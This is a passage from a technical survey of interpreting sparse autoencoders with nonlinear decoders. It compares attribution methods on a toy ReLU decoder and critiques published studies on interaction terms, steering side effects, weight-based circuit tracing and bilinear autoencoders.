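Let a, b and c be three perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the decoder be

D(z₁, z₂) = z₁a + z₂b + 2·ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)c

When both features have value 1, the reconstruction is a + b + 2c. When only feature 1 is active, also at 1, the ReLU is zero and the decoder gives a. Feature 2 alone gives b. The separate reconstructions sum to a + b, so the interaction is 2c.

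There are two correct ways to calculate how much feature 1 contributes to a + b + 2c, the reconstruction from the code (1, 1). Decoding feature 1 alone gives a, which is its effect without feature 2. Removing feature 1 from the code leaves b, so its effect on this particular reconstruction, where feature 2 is also active, is a + 2c.

Removing feature 2 instead takes away b + 2c. The two losses add up to a + b + 4c, which counts the c component twice because it disappears when either feature is missing. Removing both features from the code at once takes away only a + b + 2c.

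Gradient times activation is a popular shortcut that avoids decoding a separate code for each feature. It multiplies the feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. At (1, 1) the ReLU is on, so the derivative with respect to feature 1 is a + 2c. Multiplying this by the feature's value of 1 gives a + 2c, which contains the same double count as before.

Two other methods always produce contributions that add up correctly. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline, here the code (0, 0), to the actual code and averages the derivative along the way:

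contribution of feature i = zᵢ × average over t from 0 to 1 of ∂D/∂zᵢ at the code tz

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the code is (t, t), and the ReLU is off until t = ½ and on afterwards. The derivative with respect to feature 1 is therefore a on the first half of the path and a + 2c on the second, so its average is a + c.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The analyst adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each feature adds. Feature 1 adds a if it comes first and a + 2c if it comes second, so its average is again a + c.

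| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode each feature alone | a | b | a + b |
| Remove each feature from the code | a + 2c | b + 2c | a + b + 4c |
| Gradient times activation | a + 2c | b + 2c | a + b + 4c |
| Integrated gradients from zero | a + c | b + c | a + b + 2c |
| Shapley values | a + c | b + c | a + b + 2c |

The last two sums equal the reconstruction. But removing a feature from the code (1, 1) never subtracts a + c from the output, and no feature produces a + c on its own. Both methods split the interaction equally by convention, not because of any property of the decoder.

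The conventions can also disagree. At the code (2, 1), the reconstruction is 2a + b + 4c. Shapley values split the 4c into 3c for feature 1 and c for feature 2, while integrated gradients splits it into 2⅔c and 1⅓c. The attributions also depend on the baseline. At the code (1, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients attributes b + 2c to feature 2 and nothing to feature 1, because feature 1 does not change along the path. With a linear decoder and a baseline of zero, every method in the table attributes zᵢdᵢ to feature i.

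### Agreement between attribution methods

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether a feature ranking is right when several methods roughly agree on it. They used a nonlinear readout instead of a nonlinear decoder. They encoded film reviews with a linear SAE on GPT-2 small and trained two readouts, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, to classify each review as positive or negative. They then divided each readout's output among the features using integrated gradients, gradient times activation and SHAP, a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values.

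The three methods are algebraically identical for the linear readout, but for the nonlinear one, their rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. To test whether the rankings matched the features' effects on GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of this change, and their correlations with its direction were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

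Part of the mismatch may come from the readouts. Each classified only about three quarters of the reviews correctly, and even a perfect explanation of a readout would not explain GPT-2. Attributions through an SAE's decoder do not have this problem, because they divide up a vector that the analyst can insert into the model. But the result is still a reason not to treat agreement between attribution methods as confirmation. In the example with a, b and c, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly at (1, 1), but removal and gradient times activation agree exactly on a different answer.

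Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of each change in sentiment. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. An attribution computed on the edited sentence can hardly assign weight to a feature that is no longer active there.

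### Local effects and their range

For small edits, the local effect is often enough to predict the change in output. In the example, the local effect of feature 1 is *a* when z₁ + z₂ < 1 and *a* + 2*c* when z₁ + z₂ > 1. The derivative does not exist at z₁ + z₂ = 1, because the slopes on either side differ.

The local effect of editing a feature holds until the edit switches a hidden ReLU. Suppose a hidden unit's input is currently s and changes by r for each unit of feature i. That input reaches zero, switching the ReLU, when the feature has changed by −s/r. Calculating this change for every hidden unit and taking the nearest switch in each direction gives the range over which the local effect holds.

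At the code (0.8, 0.6), the ReLU's input is 0.4 and changes at the same rate as feature 1. The local effect of feature 1 is therefore a + 2c as it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Below 0.4, the ReLU is off and the local effect is a. Gradient times activation uses a + 2c for the whole range, so it predicts that removing feature 1 will take away 0.8a + 1.6c, but removal actually takes away 0.8a + 0.8c. At (1, 1), the ReLU turns off only when feature 1 reaches zero, so gradient times activation matched removal exactly.

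In a decoder with one hidden layer, each hidden unit can switch on or off at most once as a single feature rises or falls. Removing a feature from the code of Abraham's GPT-2 autoencoder, whose decoder has 1,536 hidden units, could therefore cause at most 1,536 switches. In a deeper decoder, a unit can switch repeatedly, because earlier units change how its input responds to the feature. An analyst can still calculate the edit's effect exactly by recalculating the local effect after every switch, but for a single known edit it is easier to decode the edited code and compare the result with the original output. Knowing the range over which a local effect holds is more useful when an analyst wants to apply that effect to many edits of different sizes.

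PolySAE's polynomial decoder has no such regions. In the product version of the Starbucks example, the local effect of the star feature is (1, 0, z₂), so it changes continuously with the coffee feature's activation, z₂. When squared and cubed terms make a feature's local effect depend on its own activation too, the local effect is exact only at the code where the analyst computes it, and it predicts the output less accurately as the edit gets larger.

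### Measuring an interaction with four decodings

An analyst who does not want to divide an interaction by convention can report it separately. For two features, this takes four decodings:

interaction = D(both) − D(only 1) − D(only 2) + D(neither)

In the example, this is (a + b + 2c) − a − b + 0 = 2c. The formula cancels the bias and each feature's individual contribution, so it gives exactly zero for every pair of features when the decoder is linear.

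On a real input, "neither" means that the two features are zero while all others keep their values. Those other features can change the measured interaction. Suppose a third feature also feeds the ReLU, so that the last term of the decoder is 2·ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 1)c. If feature 3 is inactive, the interaction between features 1 and 2 at value 1 is still 2c. If feature 3 is also at 1, the c components of the four decodings are 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Feature 3 alone brings the ReLU to its threshold, so the output increases linearly as the other two are added. An interaction measured with every other feature at zero may therefore be absent on real inputs, and one that is absent in that measurement may appear on real inputs.

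The difference between the two results, −2c, is a three-way interaction. Measuring it takes eight decodings, one for each combination of the three features. Measuring an interaction among m features takes 2ᵐ decodings.

Measuring every pairwise interaction among 64 active features takes 2,081 decodings per token: one of the full code, 64 with one feature removed and 2,016 with two removed. This is feasible for a sample of tokens but not for a large body of text. Measuring three-way interactions as well would take another 41,664 decodings. Computing exact Shapley values for a general decoder would require decoding all 2⁶⁴ combinations of features, or about 18 billion billion. Analysts can estimate the values by adding features one at a time in random orders, which takes 65 decodings per order.

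If the same hidden units of a ReLU decoder are on in all four decodings, the decoder acts as a single linear map plus a constant on those codes, and the interaction is zero. With one hidden layer, the analyst can use each unit's input and the two features' weights to calculate that unit's contribution to the interaction. The analyst can then skip decoding for pairs of features that no hidden unit can combine.

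### PolySAE's interaction weights

Koromilas and colleagues define the strength of a pairwise interaction in PolySAE as the length of the pair's coefficient vector, scaled by the learned weight of the quadratic term. They calculated it for about 50 million pairs formed from the 10,000 features with the highest total activation on GPT-2 small. They also counted how often the two features in each pair were active on the same token in a million web texts.

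The strength of PolySAE's interaction terms had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the features co-occur. The correlation would be high if the terms merely recorded which features appear together. For comparison, the covariance between the activations of each pair of features in a standard SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. The researchers conclude that PolySAE's interactions reflect composition largely independently of how often features occur together.

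The comparison is not like for like. PolySAE's strengths come from its decoder weights alone, while the covariance comes from activations on the same texts as the co-occurrence counts. For features that are either on or off, the covariance is

(share of tokens with both) − (share with feature 1) × (share with feature 2)

If two features are each active on 1% of tokens and both active on 0.5%, their covariance, treating each as on or off, is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, almost the same as their co-occurrence rate of 0.005. Covariance and co-occurrence are therefore highly correlated almost by construction, and the covariance of PolySAE's own features would probably show this too. A fairer baseline would also come from weights, for example the overlap between two decoder directions in the standard SAE.

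A correlation near zero rules out the explanation that the weights copy co-occurrence, but it doesn't show that they represent composition, because we would expect the same result from random interaction vectors. This is a serious concern because all pairs share the same 64 vectors, so training on pairs that occur together also changes the coefficients of pairs that never do. Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in pairs with strong weights and few co-occurrences. Some of these may be genuine compounds, like star and coffee, and others may be by-products of the compression.

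The PolySAE researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge how many feature interactions are meaningful. Of the 50 million feature pairs, 292,361 had interactions of more than negligible strength, and GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of those. For each pair, it received the tokens that most activate each feature and sentences in which both are active, and rated from 0 to 1 how well the sentences matched the concept the two features imply together. It scored 8,550 of the pairs (12%) above 0.9. The researchers conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its ordinary features.

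However, the judge rated whether two features make sense together in a sentence, without seeing what their interaction adds to the reconstruction. A "morning" feature and a "coffee" feature could both be active in a sentence about morning coffee and score highly even if their interaction vector pointed in an irrelevant direction. A linear SAE with the same two features could get the same score with no interaction.

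Koromilas and colleagues report no scores for a control group, such as random pairs or pairs with negligible strength. The right control would be pairs that occur together about as often as the scored ones but have almost no interaction. If only 1% of those scored above 0.9, the case for PolySAE would be much stronger, but if 12% did, we could learn nothing about the interaction terms from the 8,550 pairs.

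One could also test the interaction terms directly by deleting each high-scoring pair's interaction from the reconstruction, keeping both features' individual contributions, and measuring how much the error rises and the model's next-word predictions worsen. Deleting interactions of the same size from other active pairs would give a baseline. This would distinguish interactions that the reconstruction depends on from pairs that merely have a sensible description.

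### Predicting the side effects of steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict the effects of steering edits before making them, using linear SAEs on four models. For each of 300 features per model, Duan added the feature's decoder direction to the activation at the last token in a range of contexts and recorded two outcomes. Stability measures whether the edit changes the model's output scores in the same direction across contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that the edit changes by more than a threshold.

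Duan then predicted these outcomes from statistics that require no steering: how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features (crowding), how often the feature is active and with which others, and how strongly its direction affects the output scores if one skips the layers in between. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes for features left out of the fitting. The last column shows where features predicted to do well did significantly better than those predicted to do poorly in a separate test on new text.

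| Model | Stability | Collateral | Better on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Stability and collateral |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Collateral |

These correlations are high enough to narrow down a list of candidates but too low to guarantee that a particular feature is safe to steer. The practical benefit varies by model. On Llama, the features with good predictions caused about a quarter less collateral, relative to the size of their effect on the output. On Gemma, the reduction was only 4%. GPT-2's improvement in collateral was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

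The best predictor varied across models. Crowding was best on GPT-2, the direct effect on output scores best predicted collateral on Pythia and Llama, and the length of the feature's encoder vector best predicted stability on Gemma. Researchers therefore have to refit a screening rule for each new model.

Duan motivates the predictors with a linear approximation. If φ is the activation of a later feature as a function of the current activation h, adding αd changes it by about

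α ∇φ(h)·d

where ∇φ(h) is the gradient of φ. With a linear decoder, d is the same in every context and only the gradient varies. With a deep decoder, the change in the reconstruction varies too, since feature 1 in the example adds a in some contexts and a + 2c in others, two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.45. Crowding and the direct effect on output scores then no longer have one value per feature.

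An analyst can measure this extra variation before running the studied model. The analyst takes the codes of a few hundred inputs, raises the feature by the intended amount in each, decodes them, and computes the cosine similarity between each change in the reconstruction and the average change. The similarity is always 1 for a linear decoder. For a deep decoder, a low similarity would identify features whose edits change the reconstruction in different directions for different inputs. This measure would be a natural addition to Duan's predictors, but Duan's experiments cannot show how well it would work because they use only linear decoders.

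## Tracing features through the model from its weights

With a linear decoder, an analyst can work out part of what a feature does without running the model on any text, because the feature's decoder direction is a fixed vector and many of the components that receive it start by multiplying it by a matrix. A deep decoder doesn't give each feature a single fixed vector, so it limits this analysis more than it limits naming or prediction.

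### Tokens and later features

A transformer layer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it. A vector that a feature contributes at one layer therefore stays in the sum at later layers. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one vector uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. The number

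uₜ · dᵢ

estimates how much one unit of feature i raises the score of token t. Take the direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and suppose that the output vector is (2, 1) for "ice" and (1, −2) for "fire". Each unit of feature 2 then adds 2 to the score of "ice" and subtracts 1 from the score of "fire".

The connection to a feature in a later layer's SAE is

eⱼ · dᵢ

where eⱼ is the row of the later encoder's matrix that computes feature j. If this row is (1, 1), each unit of feature 2 adds 1.4 to the later feature's input. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, one matrix product gives all 268 million connections.

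Both formulas count only the direct path at one token and leave out most of the model. Normalisation divides the activation by its overall size, so a feature has less effect when the rest of the activation is large. This changes the strength of the effect from input to input, but not the order of the tokens a feature promotes. The layers in between also respond to the feature and add their own outputs, and attention can carry the feature's influence to other tokens. A strong connection between two features also doesn't show that they are ever active on the same text.

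### Results from linear SAEs

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested how much these calculations reveal about linear SAEs on two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For every feature, they listed the tokens with the highest scores. They counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One coherent list from Gemma-2-9B includes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

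On average across layers, between a fifth and a quarter of features passed. The exact share means little because it depends on the thresholds, ranging from 10% to 50% for Gemma-2-9B. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Gemma, coherent lists are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, almost no features have them in early layers, but more than half do in the last layer.

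Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of the input tokens estimates which tokens activate the feature. In Llama's first layers, this often gives a coherent list for features whose output tokens don't form one. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and its input and output patterns look alike.

To check the output lists against behaviour, Liu and Deng took features with coherent lists and removed each one on the text that activated it most. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same position. This supports the calculation, but two details of the test weaken the evidence. They report the size of the change but not its direction, so the test does not show that these features promote their top tokens. They also matched the pairs by the length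 of the decoder direction dᵢ, but removing a feature subtracts zᵢdᵢ, so the effect also depends on the activation zᵢ. The comparison feature may have been only weakly active on text chosen for the other one, which would exaggerate the difference.

The same approach extends to attention. An attention head determines how much information each token receives from earlier ones. It computes a query at the receiving token and a key at each earlier token, takes their inner products as scores, and uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. With a linear decoder, and leaving normalisation and biases aside, the score is a sum over pairs of features,

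Σ zᵢzⱼsᵢⱼ, with sᵢⱼ = (Qdᵢ) · (Kdⱼ)/√m

where feature i is active at the receiving token and feature j at the earlier one, Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, and m is the length of the query. Every sᵢⱼ comes from the weights alone.

Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head of the next layer, ten key features would together receive more than 95% of its attention. They call a feature a key hub if it would receive, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most.

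| Model | Coherent output tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages come from a simulated competition in which every feature in the dictionary is a possible key, whereas in real text each key belongs to a token with a mixture of active features. Llama's SAEs have twice as many features as Gemma's, which makes the competition harder and may partly explain Llama's lower percentages. The formula also leaves out token position, although both model families rotate queries and keys according to it.

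The specialists do affect attention in real runs. Depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For key hubs the ratio was 9 to 37, but the absolute change was typically only around 0.001 of each later token's attention. The comparison features were again matched for decoder length but not for activation.

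Normalisation is harder to check. Liu and Deng normalise each decoder direction on its own, whereas the model normalises the whole activation. They found that skipping normalisation barely changed the ranking of features, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 in the layers tested. That comparison does not include the model's actual normalisation, which requires running the model on text.

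### One direction for each region

In a deep decoder with one hidden layer, a feature's direction depends on which hidden ReLUs are on. Let cₖ be the vector that hidden unit k adds to the reconstruction, and let wₖᵢ be the weight from feature i to that unit. One unit of feature i then changes the score of token t by

Σ wₖᵢ(uₜ · cₖ), summed over the hidden units that are on

before normalisation and later layers. Each region of the code space can therefore give a feature its own list of promoted tokens.

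The lists can contradict each other. In the earlier decoder with a, b and c, feature 1 has the local effect a when the ReLU is off and a + 2c when it is on. Suppose a token's output vector has an inner product of 1 with a and −1 with c. Each unit of feature 1 then raises the token's score by 1 when the ReLU is off and lowers it by 1 when it is on. The weights alone are not enough to determine which effect applies to a given text.

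The weights can still give limits on the score. Adding up only the negative terms gives the lowest possible score, and adding up only the positive ones gives the highest. If both limits are above zero, the feature directly promotes the token in every region. But the limits may be too wide to be useful. For example, Abraham's GPT-2 decoder has 1,536 hidden units. If half of their terms were +0.01 and half were −0.01, the limits would be −7.68 and 7.68, but with a random half of the units on, the score would typically be only about 0.2 from zero.

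The hidden units do have fixed directions because the decoder's last step is linear, so an analyst could list the tokens that each cₖ promotes. But nothing makes these units sparse, so many may be active at once, and a single unit may respond to unrelated things. Dictionaries were meant to avoid this problem with neurons.

### Riggs's objection to deep autoencoders

A circuit is a chain of features, or other components, through which a model computes something. Logan Riggs, commenting on Abraham's *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, objected that extra layers complicate circuits because they make features combine nonlinearly on both the input and output sides. Abraham's version with one dense layer on each side has three nonlinearities, while a standard SAE has only the sparsity step.

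A nonlinear decoder has no fixed vector dᵢ, and a deep encoder has no fixed vector eⱼ.

| Autoencoder | Fixed vector for outgoing connections | Fixed vector for incoming connections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Yes | Yes |
| Deep encoder, linear decoder | Yes | No |
| PolySAE | Yes, with additional vectors for products | Yes |
| Deep encoder and decoder | No | No |

PolySAE is a mixed case. Each pair of features has a fixed vector, which an analyst can multiply by the output matrix to see which tokens a combination such as "star" and "coffee" promotes beyond the two features' own contributions. Abraham mentions the linear output as one advantage of the version in which only the encoder is deep.

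Abraham accepted the objection and added it to the post. If deeper autoencoders turn out to be useful, he expects to give up this detailed analysis, but thinks "this might be okay". Researchers could still look at where features activate and test descriptions of them, and he hopes extra layers will make features more meaningful for that purpose. Both sides of the exchange agreed that there is a trade-off between sparse, accurate reconstruction and simple circuits.

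Abraham's deep features were not clearly easier to describe than standard ones, so nothing has yet been shown to make up for the loss of circuit analysis. Descriptions of the text that activates a feature can't replace that analysis, because they may not predict the feature's effects.

### Linear approximations at one input

Circuit analysis runs into nonlinearity even with standard SAEs, because much of the model's computation happens in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that contain its neurons. The usual fallback is to replace the MLP with its derivative at one input. If F is the MLP and feature j belongs to an SAE on the MLP's output, the analyst computes the gradient

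g(x) = ∇ₓ(eⱼ · F(x))

at a chosen activation x. This is an ordinary vector, so g(x) · dᵢ estimates the connection from an earlier feature i to feature j. Multiplying g(x) by the input tokens' embeddings instead suggests which tokens would activate feature j. An attention head is also linear if the analyst holds its attention shares fixed, so the calculation can continue back to earlier tokens. It then leaves out any effect on where the head attends.

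The neuron used earlier, which computes ReLU(s − 2) from the first coordinate s, shows what can go wrong. With d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8):

- At the code (2, 5), s is 5 and the connection from feature 1 is 1. The approximation predicts that removing feature 1 lowers the neuron's output by 2, which is correct.
- At (2, 1), s is 2.6 and the connection is again 1. The prediction is again 2, but the output falls by only 0.6 because the neuron switches off.
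- At (1, 0), s is 1 and the connection is 0. The approximation shows no link between the feature and the neuron, although raising feature 1 to 3 would turn the neuron on.

A gradient at one input therefore doesn't show how the feature works at other inputs, and it can mispredict the effect of a large edit at the same input. An analyst can check this by computing gradients at many inputs. If they point in similar directions wherever feature j is strongly active, their average is a reasonable summary of those cases. The average still doesn't describe inputs where feature j is inactive, which the analyst needs to understand to predict what would turn the feature on. The analyst also needs to test any surprising token from the calculation on real text that contains it.

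Normalisation can also hide a feature's contribution from the gradient. Dividing a vector by its length removes any change along the vector, so the derivative in that direction is zero. For example, if the activation is (3, 0) and a feature's direction is (1, 0), the derivative along the feature is zero even though the feature supplies the whole activation. Analysts can instead hold the length fixed at 3, which gives an effect of ⅓ per unit but ignores the real change in length.

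Tracing a path through one MLP between two standard SAEs requires only the MLP's derivative. Deep autoencoders also require the derivatives of the first decoder and the second encoder. The product of these derivatives is valid only while no ReLU along the path switches on or off.

### Bounding interactions without running text

Weights can also show which features can interact. Suppose features i and j, at given values, change the input of one ReLU neuron by p and q. The size of their interaction through that neuron cannot exceed the smaller of |p| and |q|, whatever else feeds the neuron, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, or in the opposite direction. If p = 3, q = −1 and nothing else is active, the neuron's output is 2 with both features, 3 with only i, 0 with only j and 0 with neither. The interaction is therefore 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1, whose size equals the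 limit.

An analyst can compute this bound for every pair of features at typical activation values and rank the pairs. The calculation also works for a crosscoder, an SAE trained on several layers at once. Each crosscoder feature has one decoder direction per layer, so an analyst can follow the same pair through the whole model.

For attention, the natural measure is how far sᵢⱼ lies above or below the average for feature i. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a query feature that adds 5 to every key's score does not change the attention. Liu and Deng found that average scores are positive in Gemma's middle layers and negative almost everywhere in Llama, but we can infer little from these averages alone about where either model attends.

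The ReLU bound also applies to a deep decoder with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the analyst multiplies the smaller of |wₖᵢzᵢ| and |wₖⱼzⱼ| by the length of cₖ, then adds up the results. In the decoder with a, b and c, this gives 2 at the code (1, 1), which equals the size of the interaction 2c. At (0.8, 0.6) it gives 1.2, while the actual interaction is 0.8. A small bound rules out a strong interaction for all inputs with those feature values, but a large bound doesn't show that one occurs, so the analyst still has to decode real codes to check.

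### Bilinear autoencoders

The strongest case that nonlinear features can be analysed from weights comes from bilinear autoencoders. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, compute each feature by multiplying two projections of the activation:

zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x)

More generally, a feature in these autoencoders is a quadratic form, zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. The autoencoder does not reconstruct the activation x. It reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of x, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder:

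X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

This decoder is linear. Each feature adds a fixed multiple of its own matrix, so the four properties of the linear sum hold for xxᵀ. The nonlinearity is in the step from x to its products.

An analyst can read a feature's geometry from its matrix. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular axes v₁, v₂, … (its eigenvectors) with strengths λ₁, λ₂, … (its eigenvalues), and

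zᵢ = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

If only one strength is nonzero, all activations with the same feature value lie on two parallel planes. If the strengths are 1 and 4, the activations with value 4 form an ellipse that reaches 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the strengths have opposite signs, activations with the same value form a hyperbola, because moving away from zero along one axis raises the value and along the other lowers it.

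The researchers look for manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) on which a model may arrange related inputs. In Dooms and Gauderis, one feature arranges the first digits of years in an off-centre circle, and another arranges senses of "new" in a triangle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes features of Qwen3.5-0.8B that let each Wᵢ combine several simple forms. One of these features places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another is positive on "for example" and "for instance" and negative on other uses of "for".

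The weights determine the axes of these pictures, and the researchers then project activations from real text onto those axes. The shapes and names come from the text. A quadratic form is symmetric about the origin, so an off-centre circle cannot be the shape of the form itself.

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions of the bilinear autoencoder with 8,192 features. The atomic version gives each feature one simple form, the composite version mixes a few (about 16 on average), and the quadratic version can mix any number. More mixing lowered the reconstruction error in every layer tested but made the geometry harder to read. Five axes capture most of a typical composite feature, while quadratic features spread over many more. Most bilinear versions also reconstructed xxᵀ better than a top-k SAE with 32 active features, but the comparison did not match sparsity, because bilinear autoencoders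 penalize dense activations instead of fixing the number of active features.

The researchers also compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of this penalty. Matched one to one, individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces spanned by each autoencoder's full set of features agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Different features can span the same subspace. For example, one autoencoder might have the features x₁² and x₂², and another (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. Both pairs span the same subspace and give identical reconstructions. But the first autoencoder's features are each constant along parallel lines, while the second's are constant along a circle and a hyperbola. An ellipse read from one feature's matrix may therefore depend on the training run, even when the subspace the feature belongs to does not.

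An autoencoder that reconstructs products cannot distinguish the activations x and −x, because they have the same products. This is convenient when a model stores one concept along both directions of a line, but it prevents the analyst from computing which tokens a feature promotes. Multiplying an axis v₁ by the output matrix gives a score for each token, but −v₁ describes the same axis and reverses the sign of every score. The reconstruction X̂ may also match no activation. For example, the activation (1, 2) has products 1, 2 and 4, and if the reconstruction replaces the 2 with 0, no activation has the resulting products. Inserting X̂ into the model would therefore require an extra step to choose an activation and its sign. Dooms and colleagues leave causal ablation of these features to future work.

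Bilinear autoencoders are a restricted class of quadratic models, so they don't represent deep decoders in general. We can interpret their matrices because every real symmetric matrix decomposes into orthogonal eigenvectors. Stacking three quadratic layers gives polynomials of degree eight, and polynomials of degree three or more generally have no such decomposition. A ReLU decoder isn't a polynomial, so we can use its weights to find directions and bounds for each region of the input space, but not one fixed set of axes.

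## Ablating, patching and steering features

The weights of a deep decoder limit what a feature can do, but they seldom determine what it does on a particular input. To find out, an analyst can change the feature while the studied model runs and record how the output changes. With a nonlinear decoder, the result depends on how the analyst changes the feature.

### Three ways to edit an activation

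The following procedure works for any decoder D:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and encode its activation x as a code z.
2. Change one or more features in z to get an edited code z′.
3. Decode both codes.
4. Add the difference between the two reconstructions to the true activation, and let the model continue from the result:

x′ = x + D(z′) − D(z)

The error term is x − D(z), so x′ is the edited reconstruction plus the original error. If z′ equals z, the activation doesn't change. Some autoencoders rescale activations before encoding them. Abraham's deep autoencoders, for example, divide each activation by its length, so the analyst would have to multiply D(z′) − D(z) by that length before adding it to x.

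Another method is to replace the activation with D(z′). This discards the error term, so the model's output can change even if the analyst has edited nothing. The analyst therefore has to compare the run that uses D(z′) with one that uses D(z), not with an ordinary run. Even then, the comparison measures the edit's effect starting from D(z), which is not the activation the model would normally have.

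Many steering experiments are simpler and add a fixed vector to x without encoding anything. This is equivalent to adding the difference between reconstructions if the decoder is linear, but not in general if it is nonlinear. Take the earlier decoder

D(z₁, z₂) = z₁a + z₂b + 2·ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)c

and suppose that the true activation is 0.4a + 0.5b and its code is (0.4, 0.4). The features add up to less than 1, so the ReLU is off and the reconstruction is 0.4a + 0.4b, with an error term of 0.1b. Raising feature 1 by 1 gives the code (1.4, 0.4), which decodes to 1.4a + 0.4b + 1.6c.

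| Method | New activation | Change from the true activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 1.4a + 0.5b + 1.6c | a + 1.6c |
| Replace the activation | 1.4a + 0.4b + 1.6c | a − 0.1b + 1.6c |
| Add the fixed direction a | 1.4a + 0.5b | a |

With both methods that use the decoder, the effect of changing feature 1 depends on the value of feature 2. Raising feature 1 from 0.4 to 1.4 would change the reconstruction by a + 0.8c if feature 2 were 0, and by a + 2c if it were 1. Adding the fixed direction changes the reconstruction by a in every case.

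### Steering strength

The local effect of feature 1 at (0.4, 0.4) is a, so an analyst relying on it would predict that raising the feature by 1 adds a. The actual change is a + 1.6c. The missing term, 1.6c, is longer than a, and the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes is only 0.53.

The error depends on how far the analyst raises the feature. Raising it by s changes the reconstruction by

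s·a + 2·ReLU(s − 0.2)c

Increasing feature 1 by 0.1 adds 0.1a, as predicted. Increasing it by 0.5 adds 0.5a + 0.6c, and increasing it by 2 adds 2a + 3.6c. With a linear decoder, stronger steering moves the activation further in the same direction, but here the direction changes as the strength grows. If a makes the model write about stars and c makes it write about Starbucks, the model would switch from stars to Starbucks as steering gets stronger. Lowering feature 1 from 0.4 to 0 removes only 0.4a, so raising and lowering the feature don't always have opposite effects.

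Steering through the decoder also takes more work during text generation than steering with a fixed direction. The other active features change from token to token, so the analyst has to encode the activation and decode two codes at every token.

### Average values and patches

Some analysts ablate a feature by setting it to its average instead of zero, to remove what is special about one input and keep what inputs have in common. The average value produces the feature's average contribution if the decoder is linear, but it may not if the decoder is nonlinear. Suppose feature 2 is at 0.6, and feature 1 is 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half. The c component of the reconstruction is then either 0 or 1.2, which averages 0.6. Setting feature 1 to its average of 0.5, a value it never takes, gives a c component of only 0.2. A better approach is to insert feature 1's values from randomly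 chosen inputs one at a time and average the model's outputs.

Patching can miss an interaction or count it twice, depending on the direction of the patch. If an analyst patches features one at a time from an input with code (1, 1) into an input with code (0, 0), the c component never appears. In the opposite direction, each single patch removes all of the c component, so it is counted twice, just as it is when features are removed one at a time. Patching suspected pairs together, in both directions, reveals the interaction.

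### Audits of linear SAE features

Interventions on features can fail even when the decoder is linear. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether an SAE feature with the right direction also has the right effect. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and counted a known feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some decoder direction. For each match, Bal presented the known feature alone, removed the matching SAE feature from the code and measured the change in the network's output.

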